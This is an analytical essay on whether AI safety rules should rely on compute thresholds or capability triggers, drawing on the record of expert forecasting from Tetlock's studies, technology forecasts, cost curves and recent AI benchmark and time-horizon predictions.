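# What the record of expert forecasting implies for AI rules set in advance

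## The argument and its terms

Governments have begun to write safety rules for the most capable AI models, and each rule must specify which models it covers and when its duties begin. One way is to set a numerical threshold in advance, usually for the amount of computation used to train a model. Another is to name a dangerous ability and have the duties begin once a test shows that a model has it. The choice depends partly on how well people can predict the technology's development, and experts have often been wrong about that.

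The question became pressing in the United States on November 30, 2026, when Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, called for a federal safety law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The same day David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that a proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOP (ten trillion trillion arithmetic operations) would burden small developers, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Congress may take up the matter soon because Democrats, whose leaders have joined calls for an AI bill, take control of both houses in January, according to Stanton's *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026).

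### Four premises and a conclusion

Sacks complained about cost. A more general case against such lines starts from the record of expert forecasting, and in full it runs like this:

1. Experts forecast technology and its economic effects poorly.
2. A rule fixed in advance is only as good as the forecast behind it.
3. A trigger tied to an observed capability needs no such forecast.
4. The observation comes early enough to act on.

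So AI rules should favour capability triggers, which are conditions written in advance that impose a duty once someone observes that a model can do a specified task.

Writers who distrust forecasts often give only the argument's first premise. Bailey (2023), in *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research*, argued from old prophecies of doom, including Bertrand Russell's 1963 estimate that the odds were three to one against humanity surviving the century. Price (2024), in *The Future of Technology is Tough to Predict*, recalled predictions that the internet would collapse without net neutrality, and concluded that lawmakers should leave alone problems that do not exist yet. *Cochrane's Law* quotes the economist John Cochrane's claim that nobody, going back to the abacus, has ever foreseen the social and political consequences of a new technology. Writers pick examples like these because the forecasts failed,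 and without a count of the forecasts that came true, the examples cannot show how often experts are wrong. They are also a more natural argument for having no rule than for having a rule with a different trigger.

The Princeton researchers Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) gave stronger grounds for the claim in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. A forecaster, they wrote, can justify a probability to a sceptic only by citing the frequency of similar past events, a theory they both trust, or personal judgment backed by a good record. Insurers have data on many past car accidents, and scientists can extrapolate from thousands of small asteroid impacts to the rare large ones. Human extinction caused by AI has no comparable past events and no theory behind it, and Narayanan and Kapoor see no reason why skill at predicting elections should carry over. According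 to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), they advise governments in their book *AI Snake Oil* not to act on speculative estimates of future AI risks. Their argument is strong for extinction probabilities but much weaker for, say, how much computation developers will use in two years' time, because forecasters can extrapolate that from past use.

Bad forecasting leads to bad rules only when the rules depend on forecasts. A compute threshold, which is set at an amount of training computation, depends on the forecast that this amount will keep separating the dangerous models from the rest. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explains that developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation, and quotes the AI researcher Sara Hooker, who calls hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". A fixed threshold also covers more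 models every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median projection of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028.

Still, forecasting the link between computation and danger differs from forecasting productivity or employment, and experts could be much better at one than the other. Evidence for the opening premise therefore counts against a rule only to the extent that it concerns the kind of forecast the rule uses. A rule also depends much less on lawmakers' initial beliefs if they provide for regular revision.

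Capability triggers could offer a way around the problem. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes their form: if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer delays release or even development until they are. Its example is a model that could walk a novice through constructing a weapon of mass destruction. Someone who expects such a model next year and someone who thinks it will never exist can both accept the rule, because the sceptic expects it to require little beyond testing.

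A rule with a trigger still depends on forecasts. Before any model has the abilities in question, somebody has to guess which of them would be dangerous and which safeguards would be enough. The Carnegie Endowment primer gives the hypothetical example of a company predicting when its models will reach the trigger, so that it can have the safeguards ready by then. A trigger lets lawmakers write the rule without first agreeing on a date, which is a real gain but a smaller one than the third premise states.

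The argument also depends on timing, and it fails if the warning comes too late to use, however badly experts forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor, who oppose basing policy on extinction probabilities, grant that with such risks "by the time there is concrete evidence, it may be too late". The Carnegie Endowment proposes a buffer, so that the duty begins when tests suggest that the ability is near, before it is clearly present. Whether a given buffer is wide enough depends on how fast models improve and how fast institutions react. Amodei is pessimistic about the institutions in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, where he compares them to Tolkien's Treebeard, a sentient tree who needs a full day to say hello.

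### What "fixed in advance" means

The phrase "rules set in advance" is ambiguous because it can refer to either compute thresholds or capability triggers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares a quantity with a set value and puts whoever exceeds it under more scrutiny. The quantity can be training compute, as in the European Union's AI Act (10^25 FLOP) and a since-rescinded executive order of President Biden's (10^26 FLOP), or a model's score on a test of finding software vulnerabilities. Much of the literature calls capability triggers "capability thresholds" or "tripwires". Compute thresholds and capability triggers are both ex ante rules, meaning legal duties that apply before any harm has occurred.

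Rules based on training compute and rules based on a model's abilities differ in what somebody has to measure. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Its unit, the FLOP, is one floating-point operation, such as a single multiplication of two decimal numbers. Lawmakers use this input as a measurable proxy for the danger that concerns them because models trained with more compute tend to perform better, a pattern described by scaling laws. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) calls the proxy simple and clean but imprecise. A model's abilities are more closely tied to the danger, but *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that they are a proxy too. A model that could help with a cyberattack does no damage until someone uses it for one.

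A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score different models, which lets them compare models and follow progress over time. A capability evaluation is any test of whether a model can do a particular thing, often a dangerous one, and it may use a benchmark or something much more elaborate. In the weapons example, the ideal evaluation would ask novices with access to the model to build the weapon, and would compare them with a control group without access. Nobody can run that experiment, so evaluators use harmless laboratory stand-ins or, more often, questions that are easier than the real task. A model that does badly on these questions probably cannot do the real task, but doing well on them does not show that it can.

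The two quantities also become known at different times. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, when it draws up the budget, and can track it during training. It can test unfinished versions of the model too, but the final test results come only after training. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that regulators can hardly require good practice in choosing training data from a developer who learns only after training that the rule applies to it.

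It also matters who does the measuring. Developers know their own training compute, but outsiders can check the figure only if they can monitor the computers involved. Outsiders can repeat a capability evaluation if they have access to the model, and government institutes in the United States and Britain have tested models before release. In both cases, the developer's word alone is a weak basis for a rule. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier AI rule in New York that let companies judge for themselves whether it covered them, and few visibly complied.

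AI rules can use both compute thresholds and capability triggers. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defend compute as a first filter because it correlates with risk and regulators can know it early, but they would use capability evaluations to determine which safeguards a model needs. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* goes further and warns against using compute to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead. Many defenders of compute thresholds already accept that rules should favour capability triggers for the decisions that matter most, and disagree only about whether a compute threshold should come first.

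Under case-by-case discretion, an official decides about each model without a criterion written beforehand, so developers cannot know the outcome until it is announced. Under liability, a court makes someone pay after harm has occurred. Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks prefers liability to an approval regime. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei says he wants regulation in addition to liability.

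### How to score a forecast

Testing the claim that experts forecast poorly requires a measure of accuracy. Much of the evidence comes from tournaments, in which many people assign probabilities to the same questions and the organisers score the forecasts once the outcomes are known. A superforecaster is someone with a proven record of accuracy in these tournaments. The term comes from Philip Tetlock's twenty-year study of forecasting. Superforecasters tend to have training in methods such as combining varied information and guarding against psychological bias. They do not need to know much about the subject of a question, so comparing them with specialists gives some idea of what expertise adds.

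Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 80% of the events she rates 80% likely will happen. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better.

Suppose a forecaster gives 80% to three events and two of them happen. Each success adds (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and the failure adds (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64, so the score is (0.04 + 0.04 + 0.64) / 3 = 0.24. Saying 50% every time would have scored 0.25, which is only slightly worse. Three forecasts are also far too few to prove much. Two out of three is 67%, well below the stated 80%, but a perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives 80% to three independent events will see at least one fail almost half the time.

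A single score does not show how a forecaster went wrong, which can matter more than the score to someone writing a rule. Suppose a regulator asks a panel when AI models will reach each of ten dangerous abilities, and every date the panel gives is four years too late. If she knows about this bias, she can subtract four years from each date and keep using the panel. If she doesn't know, the bias is worse than random error of the same size, because the mistakes never cancel and all her rules take effect late.

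The panel might instead be overconfident. Its dates are right on average, but it gives ranges of one year when the actual dates spread over ten, or it assigns a 95% probability to events that happen 70% of the time. The central estimate is still useful, but the regulator needs a wider margin around it and a quick way to change the rule when events fall outside it.

The worst case for the regulator is a panel that cannot tell likely events from unlikely ones. Suppose three of the ten abilities will appear within five years. A forecaster who gives all ten a 30% chance is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.21, but has told the regulator nothing about which three to prepare for. Another forecaster gives 60% to five abilities, including the three that do appear, and 0% to the rest. She is just as well calibrated and gets a better score, 0.12. No adjustment can make the flat 30% forecasts useful,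 because they contain no information about which abilities are more likely. Evidence of this failure would weaken the case for rules with fixed numbers more than evidence of bias or overconfidence would, since those are reasons only to choose a different number or make it easier to revise. It would also weaken the case for capability triggers, because whoever writes the trigger has to pick which abilities to name.

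Skill at forecasting rare events is hard to check. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who work on separate sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always states the true probability. The other does the same, except that she never goes below 1%. Each would have to make on the order of a trillion forecasts for the better one to have a 95% chance of getting the better Brier score. The number is so large mostly because they forecast separate events, which lets luck outweigh the small difference in skill. If both forecast the same events, a rough calculation gives around a hundred thousand, which is still more than anyone will make in a lifetime. We therefore couldn't tell from a forecaster's excellent record on everyday questions whether she was putting 1% on a catastrophe whose real chance is one in a million.

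## How well experts forecast politics and technology

The best-known evidence that experts forecast poorly comes from Philip Tetlock's twenty-year study, reported in his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He recruited 284 experts from politics, universities, business and journalism, and asked them about events inside and outside their own subjects. Each question offered three outcomes, such as economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. The experts rated the likelihood of each outcome from 0 to 10 (Collins, *Expert Political judgment*). The Long Now Foundation (2007) reports 28,000 forecasts and WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game* reports more than 82,000, probably because the larger figure includes each of the three ratings as a separate prediction.

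According to the summary in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, the average expert did only slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than a simple rule that always predicted more of the same. Collins notes in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that statistical models also did better than the experts, while people without expertise did worse than the experts.

Random guessing is harder to beat here than it sounds, because each question offered only three plausible outcomes, and experts got no credit for ruling out outlandish ones. Their failure to beat simple extrapolation is more damaging, but it is a poor reason to give up on forecasts. If a trend line predicts better than a panel of experts, lawmakers can write the trend line into the rule.

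Tetlock called some of the experts hedgehogs, because they explained events with one big idea, and others foxes, because they drew on many smaller ones. The foxes were less overconfident and better at telling likely events from unlikely ones, which is the ability a regulator needs most.

Accuracy depended heavily on how far ahead the experts were looking. In his later book *Superforecasting*, quoted in Sempere's *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, Tetlock wrote that accuracy in his study fell towards chance for forecasts five years ahead. He knew of no evidence that anyone could predict politics or economies ten years ahead, beyond the obvious and occasional lucky guesses.

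Experts do seem able to forecast some political questions further ahead. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock and colleagues, 2023) revisits questions from 1988 and 1997 about whether countries' borders or nuclear status would change, some of which could not be settled until 2022. According to Sempere, the experts' Brier score at 25 years was 0.07. Borders rarely move, however, so a forecaster could get a low (good) score without much skill. If 5% of the changes in question had happened, someone who ruled out every one of them would have scored 0.05.

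Tetlock objects to the popular version of his result. In 80,000 Hours' *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes, why keep your politics secret*, he said that citing his book as a reason to ignore experts on Brexit was "a somewhat dangerous misreading".

### The Good Judgment Project

In his next large study, Tetlock examined whether forecasters could improve. From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a tournament in which five university teams forecast hundreds of political, economic and military events. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led one of the teams, the Good Judgment Project, which won in all four years.

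The project ran experiments within the contest. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports those from the first two years. The forecasters were volunteers with at least a bachelor's degree. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in teams, and gave some of them a 45-minute course in probability. The course taught them to start from how often similar events had happened, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence. After the first year, the researchers named the 60 best forecasters, about the top 2%, superforecasters and put them into five elite teams.

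The table shows average Brier scores in the second year for questions that stayed open for at least a month. Mellers and colleagues added up the squared errors for both answers to a yes-or-no question, so a forecast scores twice what it would in the earlier examples. On this scale, a forecast of 50% scores 0.50.

| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
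| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| In teams, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| In teams, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Untrained volunteers working alone were at first only a little more accurate than someone who answered 50% to every question. The superforecasters were about as accurate in the first week as those volunteers were in the last week, when the volunteers had weeks or months of extra news to draw on.

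The superforecasters' lead had several sources. The researchers chose them for their past results and put them on teams together. They also worked much harder, making 7.8 predictions per question, compared with 1.6 for members of ordinary teams. Luck does not explain the lead, because lucky forecasters would have slipped back towards the average the following year. *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers et al., 2015) reports that the superforecasters did not do so in either of two successive years.

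Training had a smaller effect, 6% to 11% in each year, according to Mellers, McCoy and colleagues (2023) in *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*. They also describe how the project combined many forecasts into one, giving more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, then pushing the average away from 50%, for example from 70% to 90%. This helps when forecasters hold different evidence. If ten people each have a different piece of evidence for the same event and each say 70%, someone with all ten pieces would be more confident than 70%. The superforecasters had already shared what they knew, so their averages needed no push. More than half of the gain from training, teamwork and elite teams came from reducing random scatter in people's judgments. This surprised the researchers, who had expected the training mainly to correct biases.

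All these gains come from short-range questions, which stayed open for 102 days on average and 418 at most. Short questions also make it easier to learn, since a forecaster who answers a hundred of them in a year soon finds out whether events she gives an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time. Weather forecasters get this kind of feedback constantly, and *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* cites them as an unusually well-calibrated profession. A person who makes ten-year forecasts may get only three or four rounds of feedback in a career. Superforecasters later forecast threats to humanity's survival in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, under conditions very different from those in which they had proved their skill.

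### Predicting inventions

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed one hundred innovations that they thought "very likely" by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had a panel of technologists and futurists grade the list, and the panel judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely. "Very likely" forecasts should come true far more often than that, so Kahn and Wiener were badly overconfident.

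The 1967 forecasts were much more accurate for computers and communications, where about 80% were right, than for the other fields taken together, where fewer than half were. Albright attributes this to the fact that computing and communications equipment was already getting steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967, so forecasters had a trend to follow. Trends were a poor guide in other fields. The economist John Kay, reviewing the same list, notes that we have no undersea colonies and do not light cities with artificial moons. Kay argues that anyone who had projected the pace of the 1960s would have expected far too much progress in materials, transport and medicines, and too little only in electronics.

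*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) reports the worst results. It examined forecasts that gave a year for some event, and counted a forecast as successful if the event came within 30% of the forecast's horizon on either side, so a ten-year forecast had a margin of three years each way. About 38% of forecasts with horizons of up to ten years succeeded, compared with 14% of those with horizons of eleven years or more. Of the nine forecast attributes tested, only the method and the horizon made a statistically significant difference. A related 2012 study for the Pentagon, by one of the same researchers, found that quantitative trend methods predicted timing better than opinion did, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026).

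The predicted dates were too early about as often as too late, as Fye and colleagues also found. A regulator therefore cannot correct the forecasts by moving every date earlier or later, and instead needs to allow a wide margin around each one.

Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, found a far better record. They took 81 predictions about military technology in 2020 from five sources published between 1991 and 2000, one of them a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists scored the predictions, giving partial credit for partly correct ones. A technology counted as real if any country had a fully tested system, if it was on sale, or if it was in use, even experimentally. The average score was 0.76 out of 1. Predictions about sensing, communications and computing averaged 0.87, and those about weapons, vehicles and armour averaged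 0.65, which fits Albright's finding.

Much of the gap between 14% in one study and 76% in the other probably comes from the scoring. Suppose that someone in 1995 predicted a guided mortar round for 2020 and an army had one by 2003. Kott and Perconti would count this as a success because the round existed by the deadline. Fye and colleagues would count it as a failure because it arrived more than seven and a half years from the predicted date. Experts seem to be much better at predicting which technologies will come than when they will come. This favours capability triggers, which depend on abilities rather than dates.

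But the 76% figure has its own weaknesses. Kott and Perconti did not count the technologies that arrived without anyone on their list predicting them, and they call this perhaps their most serious limitation. For a rule that names abilities in advance, a missed ability could matter more than a false alarm. Kott and Perconti also did not compare the forecasters with a simple method. Someone who predicted in 1995 that whatever military laboratories were working on would exist in 25 years might have done just as well.

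Few other studies cover such a long range. Kott and Perconti mention one in which forecasters predicted in 1981 which of 18 developments in mental health care would happen within thirty years. The forecasters got 13 right, or 72%. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about one time in twenty, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive.

### Cost curves

The most accurate forecasts of technology predict how fast an existing product will get cheaper, which is a narrower question than what will be invented. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, collected cost and production figures for 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. They tested six formulas by hindcasting, which means making a forecast using only the data up to some past year and comparing it with what happened next.

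Two of the formulas are famous. In the general form of Moore's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage every year, while in Wright's law it falls by a fixed percentage every time total production to date doubles. Wright's law forecast only slightly better, because production tended to grow exponentially. If total production doubles every three years, a fixed fall per doubling is also a fixed fall every three years, so the formulas give the same curve. The most elaborate formula fitted past data well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the final comparison.

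The useful part for anyone writing a rule is that the size of the error is itself predictable. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with a trend. Each year the cost moves by its usual percentage plus a random shock, and later years start from wherever the shock left it. Suppose a forecaster estimates the trend from m years of past changes and looks τ years ahead. Apart from a correction for short samples, the expected squared error, measured against the variance of a single year's shock, is

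τ + τ²/m

The first term grows because each year adds another shock. The second grows faster because the forecaster's estimate of the slope is slightly wrong, and the resulting error increases every year. With five years of data, the formula gives 1.2 for a forecast one year ahead, 10 for five years and 100 for twenty. The typical error is the square root of these numbers, so it is about nine times as large at twenty years as at one. With sixteen years of data, the twenty-year figure falls from 100 to 45.

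Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies, using more than 6,000 hindcasts up to twenty years ahead. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted because good and bad years tend to cluster. Adding a parameter for this clustering made the formula fit. They chose the parameter's value to fit the same errors, so the match in overall size proves little. The match in how the errors grow over twenty horizons is better evidence.

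Farmer and Lafond forecast the price of solar panels from 33 years of data, in which it fell by about 10% a year. Their method puts the price in 2030 at less than a fifth of its 2013 level, with about a 5% chance that panels will be no cheaper than in 2013. A forecast with probabilities is much more useful to a regulator than a single predicted price, because she can decide how much risk to accept and set her margin to match. For comparison, expert forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by a factor of about three for several decades.

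Farmer and Lafond's choice of data partly hides a weakness in their method. They began with 66 technologies and dropped 13, including nuclear power, whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole period. A forecaster in 1960 could not have known to exclude nuclear power. Technologies that improved faster also had larger random shocks, which makes rapid progress harder to predict. Trends sometimes break, too. Around 2010, the cost of reaching orbit began to fall faster with each doubling of payload, according to *From Sputnik to Starship* (2026). Farmer and Lafond's data include several such breaks, so their reported errors already allow for breaks of that size and frequency.

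Cost curves also don't show what people will do with the cheaper product. Kay points out that automated grocery stores, another item on the 1967 list, are technically feasible but we don't want them. Similarly, a forecaster could correctly predict the price of computation in 2030 without knowing what a model trained with it could do.

### Which forecasts get counted

In September 2011 the Good Judgment Project's forecasters estimated the chance that a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill at least one civilian by the end of the year. The best of them started at about 20%, roughly how often such clashes had happened in past four-month periods, and lowered their estimates as quiet weeks went by. On December 11 a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. The trained teams scored 1.44, close to the worst possible score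 of 2, while untrained people working alone scored 1.31. Training improved forecasts across all 199 questions, but someone who remembered only this one would conclude that it made them worse. Collections of famous wrong predictions mislead in the same way, because they leave out the rest of the record.

Researchers who score whole sets of forecasts avoid that mistake but still have to choose which forecasts to include. They exclude vague predictions first. Kott and Perconti considered one 1992 report prescient but left it out because it gave no date, and they left out another report because its wording was too broad to check. Nobody can say whether the excluded forecasters were better or worse than the rest. Kott and Perconti also removed hedges, turning "possible if the research succeeds" into a flat prediction, which probably made the forecasters look worse than they were.

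The choice of questions can affect forecasters' results as much as their skill does. The tournament's organisers picked questions for which a sensible forecast lay between 10% and 90%, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. That suits a contest, but it excludes anything an informed person could have called nearly certain. Most of Tetlock's questions about borders, by contrast, had an easy answer. The same expert could score badly on one set and well on the other, so the claim that experts forecast poorly means little without knowing which questions they answered and how a simple rule would have done on them.

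Forecasters' scores are most misleading for rare disasters. Sempere imagines a catastrophe, such as a pandemic, that has a 2% chance of happening each year. Over a typical run of years without one, a forecaster who says 2% scores slightly worse than one who says 0%. A government that picks its advisers by their scores will therefore be relying on the forecaster who said 0% when the pandemic comes.

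## How well experts have forecast AI capabilities

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is chief scientist, asked 80 superforecasters and 89 experts about threats to humanity from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-stage process with incentives for accurate forecasts and for written arguments that improved other people's forecasts. Participants made their last changes to their forecasts on October 31, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

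Only 38 of the 172 questions had known answers by mid-2025, when the organisers scored them for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Their summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, picks out four results in AI. Three are scores on benchmarks. MATH contains problems from school mathematics competitions, MMLU has multiple-choice questions from 57 academic subjects, and QuALITY tests comprehension of long passages. The fourth is the gold-medal performance AI systems achieved at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The table shows the average probability each group had given to what happened.

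| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Any good forecaster sometimes gives 10% to an event that then happens, but four such surprises in a row are hard to attribute to bad luck. If the results were independent, the chance of all four would be about one in 30,000 by the superforecasters' estimates and about one in 500 by the experts'. But the same rapid improvement in language models produced all four results, so the forecasters may have made one large mistake that affected all four forecasts.

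Experts forecast AI progress more accurately than superforecasters, people with proven forecasting skill. The experts may have understood the technology better, or they may have been more optimistic about their own field. The climate forecasts suggest that optimism played a part, because the experts on climate technology also expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, and they were less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median forecasts were 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts.

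Over all 38 questions, the groups of participants were about equally accurate. A comparison sample of educated members of the public did far worse, scoring about as well as a participant at the 3rd percentile. Individual participants, expert or not, failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute explains that the formulas did well because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. The formulas would have done well on Tetlock's questions about borders for similar reasons.

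The median forecast was more accurate than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that it also beat the assumption of no change, but it did not beat the trend line. A legislator who wants a forecast should ask a panel rather than a single adviser, and should be suspicious if the panel departs from the trend without a good reason. This advice is based on results across all the questions, only some of which were about AI.

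More of the questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts gave it 9%.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

A tournament that takes years to score is of little use to a government that wants to know how accurate its advisers are now. In 2025 the institute set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters, with members of the public for comparison.

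In late 2025 the panel forecast the best score that any model would reach on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% within a few weeks of the survey closing on December 20, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

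The miss looks smaller when counted in problems solved. A reader commented under the institute's post that the hard set contained only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had solved one each, and three different problems between them. The median expert was therefore predicting about two solved problems in 2026 and five in 2030. Five out of 15 is also a noisy result, compatible with a true success rate from about 12% to 62%. Still, the question was about the best score by any model, so forecasters should have allowed for the chance that one of many models would score well by luck. A quarter of the superforecasters did expect much faster progress, predicting at least 60% by 2030.

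Another of the panel's questions was harder to interpret. Panelists estimated what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that a slow, moderate or rapid scenario was the best match for AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI could already do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours. A critic objected in November 2025 that people who expected less progress than this had no option to choose. One of the researchers replied that they could choose the slow scenario, since it would be the "best match" for their view.

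The critic also objected to how the institute reported the answers, and the institute corrected its wording in December. It had written that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress, when the average expert had predicted that 23% of the panel would choose that description. Suppose one person is 51% sure that 30% of the panel will choose the slow scenario, and another is 99% sure of it. Both write down 30%, so nobody can recover their probabilities from their answers. The mistake does not affect the benchmark questions, which ask for a number that somebody can later look up.

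The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports how panellists rated AI's likely effect on society by 2040, first in summer 2025 and again in spring 2026. The scale puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among the 264 panellists who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. A single revision proves little, and although 15% raised their rating by more than a point, 11% lowered it by that much. But if the panel keeps moving the same way every year, its forecasts were too low from the start, because a well-calibrated forecaster cannot know in advance which way she will change her mind.

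### Forecasting time horizons

Many forecasts are now about a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures time horizons mostly on software tasks.

In the spring 2026 survey, the institute asked its panel to predict the longest 80% time horizon that METR would have measured by the end of the year. The longest when the survey opened on April 20 was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Most of the increase that the median expert had expected over about eight months had occurred in under three weeks.

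The experts' forecast is close to the long-run trend. Going from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 hours by the end of December means doubling roughly every 215 days. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt put the long-run doubling time at about 210 days, but he estimated that it had fallen to 185 days in 2024 and 135 in 2025. At the 2025 pace, 1.5 hours in April would become about 5.5 hours by the end of the year.

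Over the longer term, the panel expected progress to be slower than even the old trend. Its median expert thought that a model would reach an 80% time horizon of eight hours by 2030, and its median superforecaster said 2028. At the old rate of one doubling every 210 days, the horizon would grow from 1.5 hours to eight in September 2027. The experts may have had reasons to expect a slowdown, but there was no sign of one in the recent data.

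Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, forecast the 50% time horizon instead. In January 2026 the best measured model, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. The long-run trend pointed to a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, but because progress had perhaps sped up, she set her median higher, at 24 hours. Her 20th percentile was around 15 hours and her 80th was around 40.

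Seven weeks later, Cotra (2026) concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that these numbers were much too low. METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, so she gave more weight to individual results. METR's set had 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and the model had solved 14 of them at least once. She now guessed the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, though she doubted METR could build tasks long enough to measure it.

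METR did build longer tasks. On November 20, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, doubling about every 3.6 months. The 27-hour figure is close to Cotra's January median and far below 100 hours. At the same pace, it would reach about 35 hours by the end of December, still within her original range.

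So her January forecast may have been right, but the comparison is imperfect. That forecast was about the old task set, and by May METR was warning that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with those tasks. Nobody knows what the old set would have shown in November. According to *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a systematic error in the human completion times could also move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. For a figure of 27 hours, that gives a range of about 12 to 62 hours, which includes most of the January forecast but excludes the March one.

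The November results also allow a guess at how accurate the panel's forecast was. In 2025, GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, about a fifth of its 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. If that ratio still holds, a 50% horizon of 27 hours corresponds to an 80% horizon of roughly five hours, which is well above the median expert's forecast of 3.4 hours and close to what the 2025 trend implied.

People who expected the trend to speed up sharply have made the opposite mistake. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario from the AI Futures Project in which AI soon takes over AI research. A commenter in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, noted that the scenario's accelerating curve put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of 2025. METR's figure was still 1.5 hours the following April. Another commenter pointed out that the scenario had models scoring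 85% on SWE-bench, a test of fixing software bugs, by the end of August 2025, when the best score was about 75%. Greenblatt had seen reasonably strong arguments that the 50% horizon could reach eight hours by that August, nearly four times what GPT-5 achieved.

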